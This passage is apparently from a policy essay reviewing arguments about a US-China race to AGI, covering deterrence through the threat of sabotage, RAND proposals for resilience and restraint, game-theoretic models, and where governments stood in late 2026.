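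Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both China and the United States do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think one might still risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual threats would slow both sides, but warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. Arnold adds that each side would have a motive to attack preemptively.

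Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A frightened government could attack a rival's data centres even without a doctrine that calls for it, and they would rather have the steps agreed in advance. That is a fair answer on escalation, but it doesn't help a government decide whether an alarm is real. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a one-shot game between the United States and China and finds that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation brings the most growth. Deterrence would then have failed, because both sides would be carrying out their threats.

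Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear of losing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. A country confident that it can survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack its rivals, much as missile submarines made it safer for nuclear powers to wait before launching.

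### Where governments stand in late 2026

American policy is closer to Tan's assumptions than to the restraint in the RAND model. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues also cite his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning.

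Roussel and colleagues see governments taking the danger more seriously. They cite the declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These steps show concern, but none commits a government to slow down.

China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues note evidence that it may care more about using AI throughout its economy. But in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the chance that China would go ahead whatever the United States did is still well below 100 per cent, and the size of the disaster still gives Washington a reason to hold back. An American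 sprint would raise that chance.
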